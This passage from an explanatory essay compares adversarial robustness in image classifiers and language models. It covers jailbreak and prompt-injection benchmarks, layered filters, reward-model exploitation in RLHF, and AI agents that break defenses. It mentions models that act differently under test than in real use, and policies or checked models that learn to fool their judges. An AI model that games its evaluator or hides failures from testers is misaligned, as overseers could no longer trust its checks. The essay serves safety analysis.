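Σ p(x)·f(x) ≤ Σ p(x)·M = M

because no f(x) is above M and the probabilities add up to 1. A perfect attacker finds the input where f(x) equals M. If even that attacker gets nowhere, M is zero and so is the average.

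A real attacker learns only about the inputs they try. Suppose a model fails on one ordinary prompt in a million, always in a way that no attacker thought to test. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would fail a thousand times a day. Its users would run into these failures without looking for them, because together they try far more prompts than any test team.

The inequality also needs the same set of inputs on both sides, and testers can't produce every input. A model might misbehave only when a message carries a valid digital signature, for example, and a tester without the secret key could never write one. Less exotically, an agent that works for weeks inside a real company sees things that are hard to fake. If a share q of real inputs lies outside the set that testers can search, the model could fail on all of them, and the guarantee weakens to

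average ≤ (1 − q)·M + q

where M is now the maximum over the inputs that testers can reach. Even if M is zero and q is only one in 100,000, the bound allows 10,000 failures in a billion prompts. A model that can tell a test from real use is an especially bad case, because its failures could all fall in the part nobody can test.

The inequality makes worst-case safety sufficient for average-case safety, but not necessary. The linear classifier in the first section was easy to attack, yet random changes would almost never have flipped its label. A language model could likewise be easy to jailbreak and still hardly ever deceive anyone by accident. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats worst-case and average-case safety as related but separate properties, since systems with similar scores on ordinary prompts can differ a lot in how easily people get around their safeguards. A long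 list of successful jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that models will go wrong when nobody is trying to make them.

### Training as the attacker

The comparison with alignment is stronger where something other than chance is choosing the inputs. Training can do this without anyone intending harm.

Carlini advised his audience not to pick a problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one that nobody can solve without solving them too. An alignment plan that works only if some model judges every input correctly, including inputs chosen to fool it, needs a solution that image researchers failed to find in ten years. Carlini said there were many ways to avoid this but didn't name any.

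FAR.AI described the trap in more detail a year earlier, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many alignment methods use a helper model to train or check the main model, and they fail if the main model can exploit the helper's mistakes.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The chatbot is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Since those answers are the reward model's inputs, training adjusts the inputs to raise a score, much as Athalye's program adjusted the pixels of a cat image to raise the probability of "guacamole".

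FAR.AI points out that reward models can be fooled into giving high scores to gibberish. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the main model drifts from its original behavior. The penalty works a bit like the perturbation bound ε, because it keeps the search near ordinary text, where the reward model is more reliable. It also limits how much the main model can improve.

FAR.AI rated the risk of exploitation as high for this method and for schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. It rated the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, where a model copies examples, because training doesn't reward the model for fooling a judge. But imitation is limited to roughly human performance.

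Tools that only inspect a finished model also got a low-to-medium rating, but developers can undo this advantage. A company is unlikely to throw away an expensive model because it failed one check. It will probably change the training and try again. Suppose a check misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time, and every retrained model still has the flaw. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

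1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and the company will release the one that passed. Image researchers have seen something similar. FAR.AI cites a 2017 study in which networks trained against simple attacks learned to mask their gradients, although adversarial examples made for another network still fooled them.

FAR.AI thought researchers could respond either by making the models robust or by designing "fault-tolerant" methods that still work when the helper has weaknesses. It preferred fault tolerance, because robustness had already received a great deal of attention with modest results. It gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These were subjective guesses, and "solved" meant that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, a much weaker requirement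 than labeling every altered picture correctly.

That lower bar is where most of the objections to Carlini's comparison start.

### Toy problems and real ones

Perhaps the image problem stayed unsolved partly because little depended on it, whereas companies have strong reasons to protect language models. Nobody needs to stop people from making a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. FAR.AI made a similar point in 2023, predicting that spending on robustness could eventually match all of today's spending on information security. It also gave a hopeful precedent from cryptography, where codemakers and codebreakers were evenly matched for decades. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its 2001 successor, AES, has withstood intense scrutiny.

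Rando and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the move to real problems, because these are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the toy problems the field had already failed to solve. More money doesn't help much if researchers can't tell which defenses work, whereas cryptographers had a clear definition of a broken cipher.

But the real problem is easier in one respect, because the attacker usually has less power. Image researchers gave the attacker a full copy of the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep the parameters secret, put filters around the model, watch for suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses it discovers. So protecting such a service isn't strictly a superset of the image problem. It becomes one if the company publishes the parameters, since attackers can then remove any filters and search for attacks on their own computers.

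### Only certain outputs are forbidden

Defending a language model is easier in one way than defending an image classifier, because the model can refuse to answer and only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier has to label every picture correctly. The history of broken image defenses doesn't reflect this advantage. The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke had to spot changes too small for people to see. A filter on a language model's answers can look for the harmful content itself, which has to be there in some usable form for the answer to help an attacker.

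A useful model can't refuse every request, and, as with unlearning, nobody has a precise rule for deciding which ones to refuse.

Results for AI agents support both sides. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several commercial models with attacks that the researchers designed by hand for each scenario. These succeeded only 5.6% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers concluded that attacks lagged behind defenses, which is the reverse of what happened with image classifiers.

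*AutoDojo* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested ten agent defenses on five models with an attacker that adapts to the defense, and found that fixed tests often made defenses look better than they were. Many of the defenses were either insecure or made the agent much less useful. Nasr and colleagues had reached attack success rates above 90% against most of the defenses they attacked, using far stronger attackers than AgentDyn's. AgentDyn's low rates may therefore partly reflect its weaker attacks.

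### More time to think

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that, with some exceptions, attacks on the company's reasoning models succeeded less often when the models spent more computation on their answers. The models hadn't been trained against these attacks, so their robustness came from a general ability. Image classifiers, by contrast, had needed special training to become robust.

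FAR.AI's testers have seen the same tendency. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) write that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model and any system monitoring its reasoning have more opportunity to notice that something is wrong. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were still easy to jailbreak when the testers ran each at its highest reasoning level.

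Attacks on a Go program suggest how the benefit of thinking longer might run out. KataGo plays Go better than any human, and it can think longer by examining more positions before each move. FAR.AI's 2023 post describes an attack that won 99% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead, but KataGo defeated it by examining just 32 positions. The researchers then found a better attack, which won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions, far more than the roughly 2,000 that make it strongly superhuman. A test using only the first attack would have missed this weakness, which thinking longer didn't fix.

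### Layers of safeguards

Developers can also put several imperfect safeguards in a row. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of attacks get through, so an attacker needs about 1,000 tries on average. The attacker does much better if the system reveals which filter blocked each try. If it is then possible to beat the filters one at a time, the average falls to about 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 tries, for the same reason that a lock is easy to open when each dial clicks. Layers also help less if the filters tend to miss the same things.

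FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, is the best public evidence that layered defenses can work. Timm and colleagues put together 1,500 jailbreaks from mostly public techniques, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 designed by an experienced tester. They tried these on four leading models, using up to 360 harmful requests across five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

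| Model | Universal jailbreaks, of 1,000 random | Of 500 designed by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) credits the two strong results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defenses. It says defenses already exist for every weakness the testers found. This differs from the record of image defenses.

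"Held" here means only that none of the jailbreaks tested worked, though. They came from a pool of more than 100 million possible combinations. If 0.3% of the pool, or some 300,000 combinations, had worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. So the random test alone can't rule out that many, assuming the sample was representative. The expert's 500 failures make that many less likely, since the expert's choices worked far more often than random ones on the two weaker models.

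The automated judges could also have missed some successful attacks. Timm and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels and found that the judges missed 23.6% of jailbroken answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would score only a little over 60% and wouldn't count as universal.

A bigger limitation is that every attack was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which learn from the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, which are the ones that resisted the fixed attacks. FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health," and given the history of image defenses, we shouldn't assume that a model that resists fixed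 attacks will also resist adaptive ones.

The focus on universal jailbreaks leaves out others that matter. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic had classed the jailbreak as potentially "narrow, non-universal" (Willison, 2026), so the leaderboard might not have counted it. Before the relaunch, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later.

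In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, Franco (2026) concluded in mid-June that even the best models remained "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The study predates the new filter, so it doesn't directly contradict FAR.AI's result, but it suggests that persistence matters.

Newer models still fail sometimes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, it reported rates on chemical weapons of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini's rate on biological weapons was 6.2%. These figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, since one success is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak. But an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 51% at the 1.4% rate and 95% at the 5.7% rate.

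Adam Gleave had asked Carlini in Vienna whether text would be easier to defend. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Gleave as fairly pessimistic until recently but now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the risk of terrible misuse, partly because of reasoning models, better monitoring, and the strong results from Anthropic and OpenAI.

That optimism seems reasonable for misuse, where the attacker is a customer. A safeguard doesn't have to be perfect to be useful if it makes attacks slow, expensive and likely to attract attention, although $14,000 wouldn't stop a well-funded group. Layered safeguards address Carlini's warning much less well when a model is trained against its own judge, the problem FAR.AI described in 2023. Training involves an enormous number of attempts, each of which gets a score, and there is no account to suspend.

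### Can AI do the checking?

Carlini feared that people would be left checking language-model defenses by hand. He helped build AutoAdvExBench, released in March 2025, to test whether AI systems could take over some of this work. It gives an AI agent the code of an image defense and 1,000 pictures to alter within the perturbation bound. The agent succeeds if it cuts the defended model's accuracy to less than half its original level. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 defenses from real research code and 24 from a teaching course, where the code had been rewritten to be easy to read.

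An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. Most of the newer agent's failures came before it reached the problem of finding a clever attack. It got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in a usable form, obtained a gradient for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and fully broke 11. When a defense masked its gradients in a way that sent the attack in the wrong direction, the agent never found the correct fix. Many human researchers had also gone wrong there.

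In the version presented at ICML 2025, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses, and Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones. These scores come from models well over a year old, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. More recently, AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

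AI can therefore do much of the searching that Carlini expected people to do. The other difficulty he raised, deciding whether an answer is harmful, remains.

People can trust an AI checker more when it reports that a defense is broken than when it reports finding nothing. The checker can supply the input that broke the defense, and a person can test it. There is no such proof when the checker finds nothing, because it may have searched badly, or the model it was checking may have learned to fool it. In the second case, the checker would be another helper of the kind FAR.AI warned about.
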